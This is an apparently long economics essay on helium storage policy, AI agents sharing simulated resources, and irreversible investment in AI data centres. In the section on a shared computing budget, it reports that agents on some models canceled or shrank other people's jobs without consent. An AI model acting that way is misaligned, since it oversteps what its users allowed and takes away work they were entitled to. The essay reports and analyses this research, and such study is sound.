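The cost of storing helium is mostly interest. Storage itself cost only four cents a year, but the $13 spent on separating the helium could have earned a return elsewhere. That $13 grows to match the cost of recovery from air after t years, where

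13 × (1 + r)ᵗ = 2,000, so t = ln(2,000/13) / ln(1 + r)

Both costs are in 1978 prices, so r is a real interest rate, with inflation taken out.

| Real interest rate | Years until $13 grows to $2,000 | What $13 from 1978 grows to by 2025, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 170 | $52 |
| 7% | 74 | $313 |
| 10% | 53 | $1,147 |

At 7% interest, storing helium in 1978 makes sense only if people will need to extract helium from air within 74 years. If that need will come later, it would be better to vent the helium, invest the $13 and use the proceeds to pay for extraction from air. No investment could buy back Hells Canyon. The argument for venting helium works only if someone actually invests the money and passes it on to the people who need the helium.

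The discount rate made little difference at Hells Canyon, but it is decisive for helium because the benefit comes decades after the cost. Errors in the estimated cost of recovering helium from air matter less. The Bureau of Mines thought it might be anywhere from $1,000 to $3,000, but at 7% interest, tripling the cost adds only 16 years to the break-even time.

GAO used a 10% discount rate, the official standard for federal investments, and still found that storage would pay. It calculated that existing plants could capture another 17.5 billion cubic feet by 1991. If the government sold this helium from 2030 onward, it would need a price of $1,475 to $1,619 to recover its costs, which is less than the $2,000 for helium extracted from air. But this comparison assumes that air will be the next-cheapest source by 2030, and GAO acknowledged that imports, new discoveries or gas containing less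 helium might come first. It expected recovery from gas containing 0.1% helium to take about five times as much energy as recovery from the rich fields. If the full cost were also five times as high, or $65, the break-even time at 10% would fall from 53 years to 17.

Epple and Lave's model includes several sources of increasing cost. According to the National Research Council's *The Impact of Selling the Federal Helium Reserve* (2000), storing helium is usually optimal in the model, except at high interest rates such as 10%, but saving all of it would be optimal only at an interest rate of zero. An earlier *Resources* article, *The Coldest Liquid*, proposed the similar rule of storing more helium until its cost, with interest, exceeds what anyone would conceivably pay for it later. At 4% interest, $12 spent in 1965 would grow to $85 by 2015 and $228 by 2040.

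Natural gas is still the main source of helium. Goodin (2026), in the U.S. Geological Survey summary *Helium and Rare Gases*, estimates the base price of refined helium in 2025 at $330, or about $67 in 1978 dollars, since consumer prices have risen about fivefold since then. At that price, helium stored in 1978 would have paid for itself at 3% interest but not at 7%. Even the 3% result is doubtful, because the $330 includes refining and the $13 does not.

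### The case that the government stored too much

By 1985 the loans had grown to $790 million with interest, and Stroup and Shaw calculated that the reserve would last 140 years at the government's current rate of use. They blamed bad forecasts. In 1959 the Bureau of Mines had expected national demand to pass a billion cubic feet a year by 1967, but demand did not reach that level until 1978. In 1969 the Bureau expected federal agencies to use 47 billion cubic feet between 1970 and 2000, but two years later it cut that forecast to 7 billion.

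Stroup and Shaw also argued that too much conservation is as bad as too little, because the engineers and steel used to store helium could have produced something else. If helium had been likely to become scarce, they said, speculators would have stored it with their own money, and would have stopped sooner when the forecasts proved wrong. They recommended that the government sell the reserve, keeping at most enough for emergencies.

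However, the lack of private storage is weak evidence that storage was a bad investment. GAO found that taxes and the lack of any policy on when the government would release its own helium discouraged companies from storing it. A company that saved helium for a shortage could not know whether the government would then sell large amounts of its own. The National Research Council noted in 2000 that nobody could tell how much private companies would have stored without a government reserve, because one had always existed.

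### Selling the reserve

In the Helium Privatization Act of 1996, Congress ordered the sale of all but 0.6 billion cubic feet of the government's helium by 2015. It set the minimum price by dividing the program's debt by the amount of helium for sale. The price was about $47 per thousand cubic feet for some 28.5 billion cubic feet, which implies a debt of $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion. Most of this was interest, since the helium had cost only about $350 million. The minimum price therefore did not depend on how scarce helium might become.

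In 2000 the National Research Council predicted that helium prices would probably remain stable through at least 2010. Private helium cost about $32 at the time and the federal price was estimated at $43, so the council thought refiners were unlikely to buy from the reserve. To illustrate the Hotelling rule, its report showed that a 3% yearly rise in the private price would close the gap by 2010. Private prices had caught up with the federal price by 2008, and refiners drew heavily on the reserve. The timing was close to that in the illustration, but the council's 2010 report gave other reasons for the rise. Demand from Asian chip and optical-fiber factories had surged, several helium plants had broken down or started late, and private sellers had raised their prices toward the federal one.

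By 2010 the reserve supplied about a third of the world's helium consumption. Up to 2008, four refiners connected to the federal pipeline had bought 96% of the helium sold in the main sales, at the fixed price. The National Research Council concluded that this policy had sped up depletion and weakened the incentive to recycle helium or develop other sources, although it admitted direct evidence was sparse. Anderson (2018), in *Economics, helium, and the U.S. Federal Helium Reserve*, found only one working paper, by Massol and Rifaat, whose market model accounted for both the small number of producers and helium's value over time. In their simulations, the government could have earned more, and companies would have vented less, if the government had run the reserve for profit until about 2034.

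Congress instead ordered full privatization in 2013. *Helium* (Goodin, 2025) reports that one company bought the last 1.8 billion cubic feet, along with the pipeline and the storage field, and took them over in June 2024. The buyer was Messer, an industrial gas company. The Bureau of Land Management transferred the $460 million in proceeds to the U.S. Treasury that December (*BLM Helium System sale provides $460 million to U.S. Treasury*, 2024). That sum is not comparable to the debt of the 1990s, because the government had already sold most of the helium before this sale.

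### The shortage of 2026

Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025. In 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck Qatari infrastructure during its war with Israel and the United States. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Russia restricted its helium exports in April to protect domestic supply. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban*.

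Chipmakers use helium to cool chips during production, and investment in AI had already raised demand for those chips. Taiwan was especially exposed because Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its imports of helium and other rare gases in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July, the United States had become the leading helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). On October 23, the U.S. Department of Energy named helium a critical material, which gives producers access to more federal financing. The Geological Survey had put helium on a similar list in 2018, then dropped it because domestic supply seemed secure.

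The evidence that chipmakers were exposed is much better than the evidence that they lost production. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a chemist, Sophia Hayes, who had not heard of any company shutting a plant. One American manufacturer said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix said early in the war that it had enough helium in stock, though it had reason to reassure its customers.

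### How much the reserve could have helped

Qatar produced about 2.3 billion cubic feet of helium in 2025, so the size of the reserve can be expressed as how long it could have replaced that output.

| Stock of helium | Billion cubic feet | Equivalent in Qatari output |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve in 1973 | 35 | 15 years |
| The extra helium in GAO's 1979 storage plan | 17.5 | 8 years |
| What the government sold in 2024 | 1.8 | 9 to 10 months |
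| The minimum in the 1996 law | 0.6 | 3 months |

These figures overstate the help, because nobody can empty the reservoir at will. As helium comes out, the pressure falls and natural gas mixes with what remains. Under the 1996 law, the government planned to withdraw 2.3 billion cubic feet a year, equal to Qatar's output, but by 2024 yearly withdrawals had fallen to about a fifth of that. The gas must also go through a purification unit that was not part of the sale, and at the end of 2024 Messer and the unit's owner were still negotiating over its use. Refined helium then travels in special containers that hold at most 1.4 million cubic feet each, so replacing Qatar's output would take more than 1,600 loads a year.

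The 2024 sale gave Messer control of the remaining helium but did not destroy any, so keeping the reserve would mainly have let the government decide who received the gas and when. The government would have had much more helium in 2026 only if it had sold less in the 2000s, when the reserve was a major global source. Selling less then would have made the shortages of 2006 and 2007 worse.

### A good decision or a lucky one

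A decision is good if it made sense given what people could have known at the time, and lucky if it turned out well for a reason they had not counted on. In 1960, supporters of the reserve wanted helium for rockets and defense and feared that the helium-rich gas fields would run out. Later supporters expected fusion reactors and superconducting power lines to need huge amounts. None of them was preparing for the loss of Qatari helium, because Qatar was not yet a supplier.

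Their forecasts were wrong about both demand and supply. The United States used about 1.8 billion cubic feet in 2025, while the lowest government projection that GAO cited was 2.4 billion for 2020. Identified resources outside the United States now exceed 1.1 trillion cubic feet, which would cover more than 160 years of world consumption if companies capture the helium when they produce natural gas. The Bureau of Mines was right to say in the 1970s that it had "no tangible basis" for predicting when the new technologies would arrive.

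However, the forecasts hardly included some of today's most valuable uses. Medical uses accounted for 0.4% of helium in 1977, whereas magnetic resonance imaging alone accounted for 15% in 2025. Chips, optical fiber and related manufacturing accounted for another 17%. Unforeseen uses like these give a stored resource quasi-option value, but unforeseen sources of supply reduce that value, so an estimate has to allow for both.

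The government earned a real return of roughly zero on its helium, before storage costs. It bought the gas for about $11 around 1968 and was selling it for $64.75 around 2010, while consumer prices rose about sixfold. At 3% real interest, the same money would have more than tripled in real terms. Some of the difference was a gain to refiners and their customers rather than a loss to the country, because the debt formula, not the market, set the sale price.

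An emergency reserve needs a different test from a reserve against exhaustion. Suppose the price is normally constant, but each year there is a probability q of a shortage that multiplies it by m. Ignoring storage costs, holding helium for the shortage is worthwhile if

q(m − 1) > r

Storing helium for a shortage that doubles the price is justified only if such shortages happen more than once every 33 years at 3% interest, or once every 14 years at 7%. The 2026 war shows that such a shortage is possible, but a single war is not enough to estimate how often they happen. By 2024 the government had other evidence, including the shortages of 2006 and 2007 and the 2017 embargo of Qatar by its neighbors. That record makes a reasonable case for having kept a small emergency reserve, perhaps several months of Qatari output. It does not justify buying 35 billion cubic feet in the 1960s, because the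 longer a unit is held before an emergency, the more interest it costs.

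## AI agents sharing a simulated fishery and a real budget problem

Fish, unlike helium, reproduce, so a community can catch some every year forever if it leaves enough in the water to breed. But where anyone may fish, nobody decides how many to leave. Researchers have given this problem to groups of AI agents, first in a simulated lake and later with a computing budget, which does not grow back. The agents often did badly. According to the economic theory of fisheries, people overfish because each of them gains by taking more, but in some of the experiments the agents did worse than purely selfish users would have.

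### The catch a fishery can sustain

A fish population grows slowly when few fish are left to breed, and also when it has nearly filled its habitat. A standard formula for yearly growth is

growth = gS(1 − S/K)

where S is the stock, K is the most the water can support, and g is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. Growth is greatest when the stock is half of K, and at that point it equals gK/4. This is the largest sustainable catch. If K is 100 tons and g is 50% a year, a lake can supply 12.5 tons a year as long as 50 tons remain. If the stock is smaller than that, the same catch will shrink it further. Some models add a collapse point, a level below which the population cannot recover even if fishing stops. Fishing past that point is an irreversible use.

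In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon showed that open access drives a fishery's profit to zero. Suppose that each boat on this lake catches 2% of the stock a year and costs $4,000 a year to run, including what its owner could have earned elsewhere. Fish sell for $10,000 a ton. As long as a boat takes in more than $4,000 a year, more boats join. They stop when the stock has fallen to 20 tons, because each boat then catches 0.4 tons, worth exactly $4,000. At that stock the lake produces 8 tons a year, enough for 20 boats, which together take in $80,000 and spend $80,000.

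A sole owner who wanted the largest yearly profit would run 10 boats and keep the stock at 60 tons. The boats would catch 12 tons a year, bring in $120,000 and cost $40,000. That is half as many boats as under open access, and they would catch more fish, but under open access no owner gains by leaving. The fish survive in this example only because they become too expensive to catch as they grow scarce.

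A single owner does not guarantee their survival either. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner may profit most by wiping out a stock that grows more slowly than the discount rate. The reasoning resembles the Hotelling rule, except that a fish left in the water breeds. Suppose fishing costs nothing and the price never changes. One more ton left in the water adds g(1 − 2S/K) tons of growth a year, and the owner reduces the stock until that return equals the interest rate i:

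S = (K/2)(1 − i/g)

With g at 50% and i at 5%, the owner keeps 45 tons in the lake. If g is only 4%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the owner earns more by catching every fish and putting the money in the bank. The owner leaves the last fish in the lake only if catching them costs more than they would sell for.

### Five agents and a lake

A fishery can therefore collapse because users compete or because an owner is impatient. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, whose rules nearly rule out impatience as the cause. Five agents, each running on a language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see everyone's catches and discuss them. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below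 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. In two other versions the agents share a pasture or a clean river, with the same arithmetic.

The largest sustainable catch from a full lake is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100.

| Start of month | Stock if agents take 50 tons (10 each) | Stock if they take 51 tons | Stock if they take 60 tons (12 each) |
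|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 86 | empty |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | |
| 6 | 100 | 38 | |
| 7 | 100 | empty | |

If each agent takes 10 tons of fish a month, they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, they empty the lake in the third month. Even if only one agent takes 11 tons and the rest take 10, the lake is empty in the sixth month, because the shortfall doubles every month along with the fish. Over a year, each agent gets 120 tons by taking 10 a month, 32 tons by trying to take 12, and 20 tons if the group empties the lake in the first month.

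Clark's explanation does not work here. A sole owner who leaves a ton in a half-empty lake has two tons a month later. Taking the ton now makes sense only if the owner's discount rate is above 100% a month.

The same trade-off faces one of five agents if the other four reliably take 10 tons each. An extra ton now leaves the lake two tons short next month, and the agent must then take two tons less to refill it. The agent could instead grab all 60 tons that the others leave and get nothing afterwards. But 10 tons a month forever is worth more than 60 tons now unless the discount rate is above 20% a month, which is roughly 790% a year. (A known final month would weaken this argument. Nobody would have a reason to leave fish behind in that month, and so nobody would have a reason to do so the month before.)

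Simple learning programs with no language model behave as this calculation predicts. In *Kant-Q* (2026), such programs learned to fish in the GovSim lake with a discount rate of about 11% a month. They kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons each, although they shared the catch unequally.

An agent loses by holding back if it cannot rely on the others to do the same. If everyone will grab whatever is in the lake next month, a ton left behind still becomes two, but the agent who left it can expect only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons, which is less than the ton it gave up. Restraint and grabbing are therefore both stable outcomes, because each agent does best by doing what it expects the others to do. The incentives alone do not determine which outcome occurs.

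### GovSim results from 2024 to 2026

The first results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested, keeping the shared resource going for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus managed it in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the others never lasted 12 months, and several small models used up the resource in the first month.

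Much of the agents' trouble seems to have been in working out how much they could sustainably catch. When the researchers asked each model to choose a catch on its own, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. They then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and runs lasted four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable catch, so runs may have lasted longer because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

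Discussion also helped, since agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22%. Neither the sentence nor the discussion changed what an agent gained from a ton of fish. But the agents' goals also mattered. When an agent instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

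In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. The fishery lasted all 12 months in every run with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's agents fished too little, catching 71 tons each, or 59% of what the lake could have supplied. The lake would have been full again the next month even if they had caught the rest, so each agent gave up 49 tons without increasing the stock.

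GPT-4o-mini, a small model, emptied the lake in the first month, but with the added sentence it caught the full 120 tons per agent. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. The fish stock survived in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock never lasted beyond the first month, because the agents fish once before they can talk.

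Newer models do better, though not reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, ran eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini but none of the strongest models of 2026. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to stay in the game, or 35 tons for the group, well below the sustainable 50. Only 29 of 40 runs lasted 12 months, and only 21 did so without any agent running out of fish. When agents could also write and vote on binding rules, 30 of 40 runs lasted 12 months without any agent running out. That increase could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

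When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, the total supply over the year was just enough for all five agents if they saved some of the early surplus. Without rule-making, only 2 of 40 runs kept all five in the game. Planning for a shrinking resource was evidently much harder for these models than limiting their use of a stable one.

### A shared computing budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied office work instead of fishing. They built 77 scenarios in which people with different goals rely on AI agents but share one resource, such as a clinic's calendar, a group food order or the testing machines for a software release. They compared a team, in which each person has a separate agent, with a single coordinator that serves everyone.

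In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The budget is simulated, but research groups face the same problem with real budgets. Unlike the fish in the lake, the tokens are not replenished. Any used on a job that never finishes are wasted, so the agents need to decide early which jobs to drop.

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that start automatically in the evening and need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs are for an executive review on Monday, Viktor's 10 are for a paper, and Omar's 40 are routine checks. Rosa has a two-part project and says Friday would be fine. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Nearly every job needs 15 hours, so each would be about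 a third done by then. The agents could fit all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's into the budget, at 99 million tokens, if they stopped the rest at the start.

The researchers scored each group by the value of its finished jobs, as a share of the best possible result. The averages over the budget scenarios were:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents that cannot send messages | 7% | 2% |
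| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |

Messages helped the teams a great deal, but they still achieved less than half as much as the coordinators. The coordinators were also far from perfect. Sonnet 5 lost two thirds of the possible value even when it had no other agent to negotiate with.

In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of 4 took some action, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Lower scores were associated with lower participation, and even more strongly with spending on jobs that never finished. However, the small and large teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole difference.

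The system let any agent cancel any job, and agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense when the budget can pay for only a third of the work, because some jobs have to stop. But a researcher whose jobs were canceled overnight would have good reason to object.

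Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. This was true even when the lead could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of 4 and 8 with a lead outperformed the coordinator. Part of that advantage came from clearer instructions, since the researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

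The other scenarios suggest that separate agents can do well once they have a common procedure. In the software-release scenarios, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents successfully booked urgent patients 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator. The agents' success rate rose to 95% when the researchers told them not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on relevant information from any caller, and to book before ending the call.

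### A recovered server that nobody tried

Agents can also waste a resource by not using it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two servers. The larger server broke down, then recovered with room for six jobs a round, while the smaller one could handle two. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed the larger server as down. Server time is a flow, so any unused slot was lost.

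In one controlled test, two models never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions unless the instructions explained that a broken server might come back. Waiting for the official report would have been reasonable if the delay had done no harm, but the deadline passed before the report arrived.

The researchers then showed agents a record of a job that had succeeded on the recovered server. Nine jobs remained, and the two servers together could finish eight in the one round left. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to the larger server, which completed six while the smaller server stood idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, overcrowded the smaller server, and its groups finished 4.9 jobs on average.

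The agents tended to make the same choice at the same time because they had identical instructions and information and could not see each other's choices. Selfishness does not explain this, because an agent that joins eight others at the larger server has a six-in-nine chance of success, while it would be certain to succeed at the empty one. Ezaki and colleagues calculated that if each agent had known the numbers and acted only for itself, the group would have finished about 7.3 jobs.

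Giving each agent its own random number, with no instruction about how to use it, helped some models. Groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini finished 7.25 jobs on average when their agents had different numbers, but only 5.1 and 5.5 respectively when every agent in a group had the same number. The numbers made almost no difference to the two other models in this test, which kept crowding the larger server. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left or when there was time for another round, so the loss depends on how tight capacity is.

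### Incentives or poor coordination

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with the calculated behavior of self-interested users. In the experiment, four agents shared an energy reserve that regrows like a fish stock, and together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round. Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when its maximum regrowth was at least that much. When the maximum was 9.2 kilowatt-hours, they could still have preserved it by cutting their demand slightly, but agents running on all three models drained it well below its most productive level.

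The researchers then calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Users who valued each round at 95% of the one before preserved the reserve, while those who valued it at 90% drained it to 58% below its most productive level on average. The AI agents' reserves fell short of that level by 39% to 58%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like impatient optimizers and that their failure was one of coordination.

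That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The agents did not know how long the run would last, and an agent that saw a 10% chance of the run ending after each round would reasonably value the next round at 90% of the current one. The agents also could not talk or see what the others had taken. Finally, the calculation produced only one approximate solution for self-interested users, and there may be another in which everyone drains the reserve because they expect the others to.

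Expectations of this kind seem to matter in GovSim too. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran it with one Qwen3.5 model, no discussion between agents, and the same payoffs throughout. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted about a quarter of the 12 months on average. With three methods in which agents predict what the others will do, it lasted between 16% and 47% of the year. The researchers explain the poor results by noting that an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When a prompt made each agent work out how to divide the resource among the whole group, it lasted 85% of the year.

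Just telling agents how they get along can affect how well they do. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told some groups of GovSim agents that they were on good terms and others that they were on bad terms. The groups on good terms did clearly better than those on bad terms in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they did not always do better than groups that were told nothing about their relationships. In Gordon's model, by contrast, boat owners' feelings about each other have no effect on how much they fish.

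Most of this evidence points to poor coordination and, in the older models, poor arithmetic. Incentives matter more when the resource cannot satisfy everyone. In Rehm's harshest setting, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. The agents often proposed rules that would remove members, but only 3.4% of these passed. Agents facing removal almost never voted for them, as self-interest predicts, but most of the agents that would have stayed didn't vote for them either. Better reasoning may not resolve such conflicts. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models built for reasoning contributed less to a common pool than other models.

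These experiments provide little evidence of how often deployed agents will exhaust a shared resource. In GovSim, the fish in the lake double every month, every agent knows exactly how the stock grows, and fishing costs nothing. Results also change with the wording. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household trash that agents had to remove, kept the same mathematical structure, and retested eight models that had failed with fish. Five of them lasted all 12 months in every run.

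The causes of failure are more likely than the failure rates to carry over to real deployments. Copies of one model may crowd the same server wherever they run, and an agent may leave a decision to others in a real research group, as in a simulated one. *Worse Together* is the closest to actual deployment because its agents use ordinary office and programming tools on behalf of people who want different things.

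The available remedies depend on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organization, systems in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents can appoint a lead agent or tell each agent which server to use. Nobody can do that on the open internet, although the resource's owner may still be able to limit what each user takes.

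Limits of that kind end open access, but they don't ensure people use the resource well. If each of the four researchers in the budget example received 25 million tokens, Nadia and Omar could each finish 13 jobs and Viktor could finish 4, which is much better than finishing almost nothing. But Rosa's project needs 90 million tokens, so her share would be wasted unless she gave it to someone else, and Omar's routine checks would receive as much as Nadia's urgent ones. The agents would still have to negotiate over who needed the tokens most.

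## Chips, power and data centres built for AI

The AI agents in *Worse Together* shared an overnight budget that could run out only because somebody had capped it. Computing time itself is a flow, so leaving a chip idle saves electricity, and perhaps some fuel at a power station, but the unused computing time can't be kept for later. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that an advanced AI data center can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the computers. An owner who has to recover $45,000 per kilowatt within five years needs about a dollar an hour from each kilowatt, whether or not anyone uses it, while the electricity to run it might cost ten cents an hour.

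But people also use the word compute for the equipment and contracts behind those hours, and these can be hard to undo.

| Commitment | What else it could serve | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designed for one type of AI model | Almost nothing | Nearly the whole price of the chip |
| General-purpose AI chip | Other AI models, some scientific computing | Low within AI, high outside it |
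| Memory factory | Phones, PCs, cars | Some refitting and lost production |
| Power plant | Anyone on the same grid | Low, unless it has no grid connection |
| Grid connection | Factories or homes nearby | Low, but the capacity cannot move elsewhere |
| Land and building | Other industry | New wiring and cooling, or demolition |
| Long supply contract | Whoever will take it over | The fall in price since signing |

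Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that equipment may be a sunk cost even if other companies could use it. A steel company can sell its mill to another steel company, but if demand for steel has fallen, the mill is worth little to any steel company. AI chips have the same problem. A company that has bought too many can rent them to a competitor, but if demand for AI falls, its competitors will have too many as well.

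Chips designed for a single job are riskier still. In 2024 the startup Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Giving up flexibility can make a chip faster, but this one would be nearly worthless if developers moved to a different type of network.

### Building now or next year

Dixit and Pindyck's factory example also applies to a data centre. Suppose a data centre costs $1,600 million to build and opens immediately. It earns $200 million this year after running costs. From next year it will earn either $300 million or $100 million a year forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%, and the company cannot recover the construction cost.

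Expected earnings are 200 a year, and 200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.10 = 2,000 today. So

Build now: 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 600

A company that waits gives up this year's earnings of 200 but can see next year's earnings before it decides. If they are high, the data centre will be worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300 and the company will build it. If they are low, it will be worth only 1,100 and the company will not.

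Wait: 0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 = 773

Waiting is better by 173, even though building now would be profitable. Pindyck works through the same example at half the size and finds the cost below which the company should build at once, which is 1,283 at the scale used here. The data centre is worth 2,200 on average, so its average value must be at least about 1.7 times its cost to justify building without waiting.

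Computing equipment often gets cheaper. If the construction cost falls by 30% during the year, to 1,120, waiting is worth

0.5 × (3,300 − 1,120) / 1.1 = 991

Very little of this gain comes from learning. A company that expected no news would also wait, because next year it could pay 1,120 for something worth 2,200, a profit worth 982 today. The news adds only 9, because a company that built in the bad case would lose only 20. When the cost stays at 1,600, the news adds 227. Falling prices therefore strengthen the case for waiting but reduce the quasi-option value.

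Prices can also rise. A 24% increase in the construction cost would cancel the gain from waiting. The IEA reports that the price of computer memory rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

Pindyck shows that hedging makes no difference to the decision to build now or wait, so a company can't avoid the problem by selling its computing in advance at a fixed price. If it sold all its future output at the expected price, it would be certain to make 600 by building now, but it could still expect to make 773 by waiting. The contract would only transfer the risk of low demand to the customer.

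### The bad-news principle

If the good outcome were 1,000 a year instead of 300, building now would be worth 4,100 and waiting 4,273. Both values are much higher than before, but the difference is still 173.

This is an example of what Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, called the bad-news principle. He argued that, for a given current return, the decision to invest now depends only on how bad the possible bad news is. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why possible good news doesn't affect that decision. A company that waits will invest once the good news arrives, and from then on it earns what it would have earned by investing earlier. Investing now and waiting differ only in what happens before the good news arrives, or if it never does.

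To see this in symbols, let I be the construction cost, P this year's earnings and B the yearly earnings in the bad case. The probability of the good case is q and the interest rate is r. The gain from waiting is

(1 − q) × [I/(1 + r) − B/r] − [P − rI/(1 + r)]

The calculation does not use earnings in the good case. The first part is the probability of bad news multiplied by the loss the company avoids, or 0.5 × 454.5 = 227. The second part is the cost of delay, which is about 55 because the company loses 200 in earnings but saves about 145 by paying for construction a year later. Bernanke (1980), in an earlier working paper of the same title, says in words that a company should invest only if delay costs more than the probability of a mistake multiplied by its expected size.

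If the data center would earn nothing in the bad case, building now would be worth only 100, while waiting would still be worth 773. To decide whether to build this year or next, a company therefore needs to know how much its data center would earn if demand turned out to be weak, not how large the AI market could become.

Waiting also makes sense only if the company expects to learn more about demand soon. If demand for AI will be just as hard to predict next year, a one-year delay costs 55 and the company learns nothing from it. The company may learn more by building one hall first than by only waiting.

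The principle may help explain why some suppliers have been slow to expand. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's report, says that manufacturers of scarce equipment are cautious about adding capacity and will probably expand existing factories rather than build many new ones. A gas turbine maker could earn a great deal from a new factory if the boom lasts, but it would still own the factory after the boom ends. The evidence is weaker for memory, since the IEA describes memory manufacturers as racing to build.

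### A rival's head start

Pindyck notes that a company may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market that has room for only one. Even a small head start can be enough to rule out waiting. Suppose two companies are each considering a data center like the one above, and one builds now while the other waits. In the good case, the early builder keeps a fifth of the customers the latecomer would otherwise have had, so it earns 360 a year and the latecomer earns 240. The table shows what each choice is worth to the first company.

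| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds now | 600 | 900 |
| Company waits | 473 | 773 |

The company does better by building now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 600, although each would have got 773 if both had waited. In the simulated fishery, agents had no reason to overfish as long as they could rely on the others. Here, trust isn't enough to make the companies wait, because a company that expects its rival to wait gains even more by building first.

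The result depends on the size of the head start and on how construction costs change. If costs stay constant, a latecomer that loses 12% of its earnings in the good case gains nothing by waiting. If costs fall by 30% during the year, the loss has to be about 26% for waiting to bring no gain.

Ordinary competition doesn't remove the reason to wait. Maoz discusses a result by the economist John Leahy for a market that any number of identical companies can enter at the same cost. When earnings rise, new companies enter and push them down again, for early and late builders alike. If such entry limits earnings in the good case to 250, building now is worth 350 and waiting is worth 523, so the difference is still 173. Competitors remove the reason to wait only if building early secures something that latecomers can't get, such as loyal customers, a place in the queue for a grid connection or a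 contract for scarce memory.

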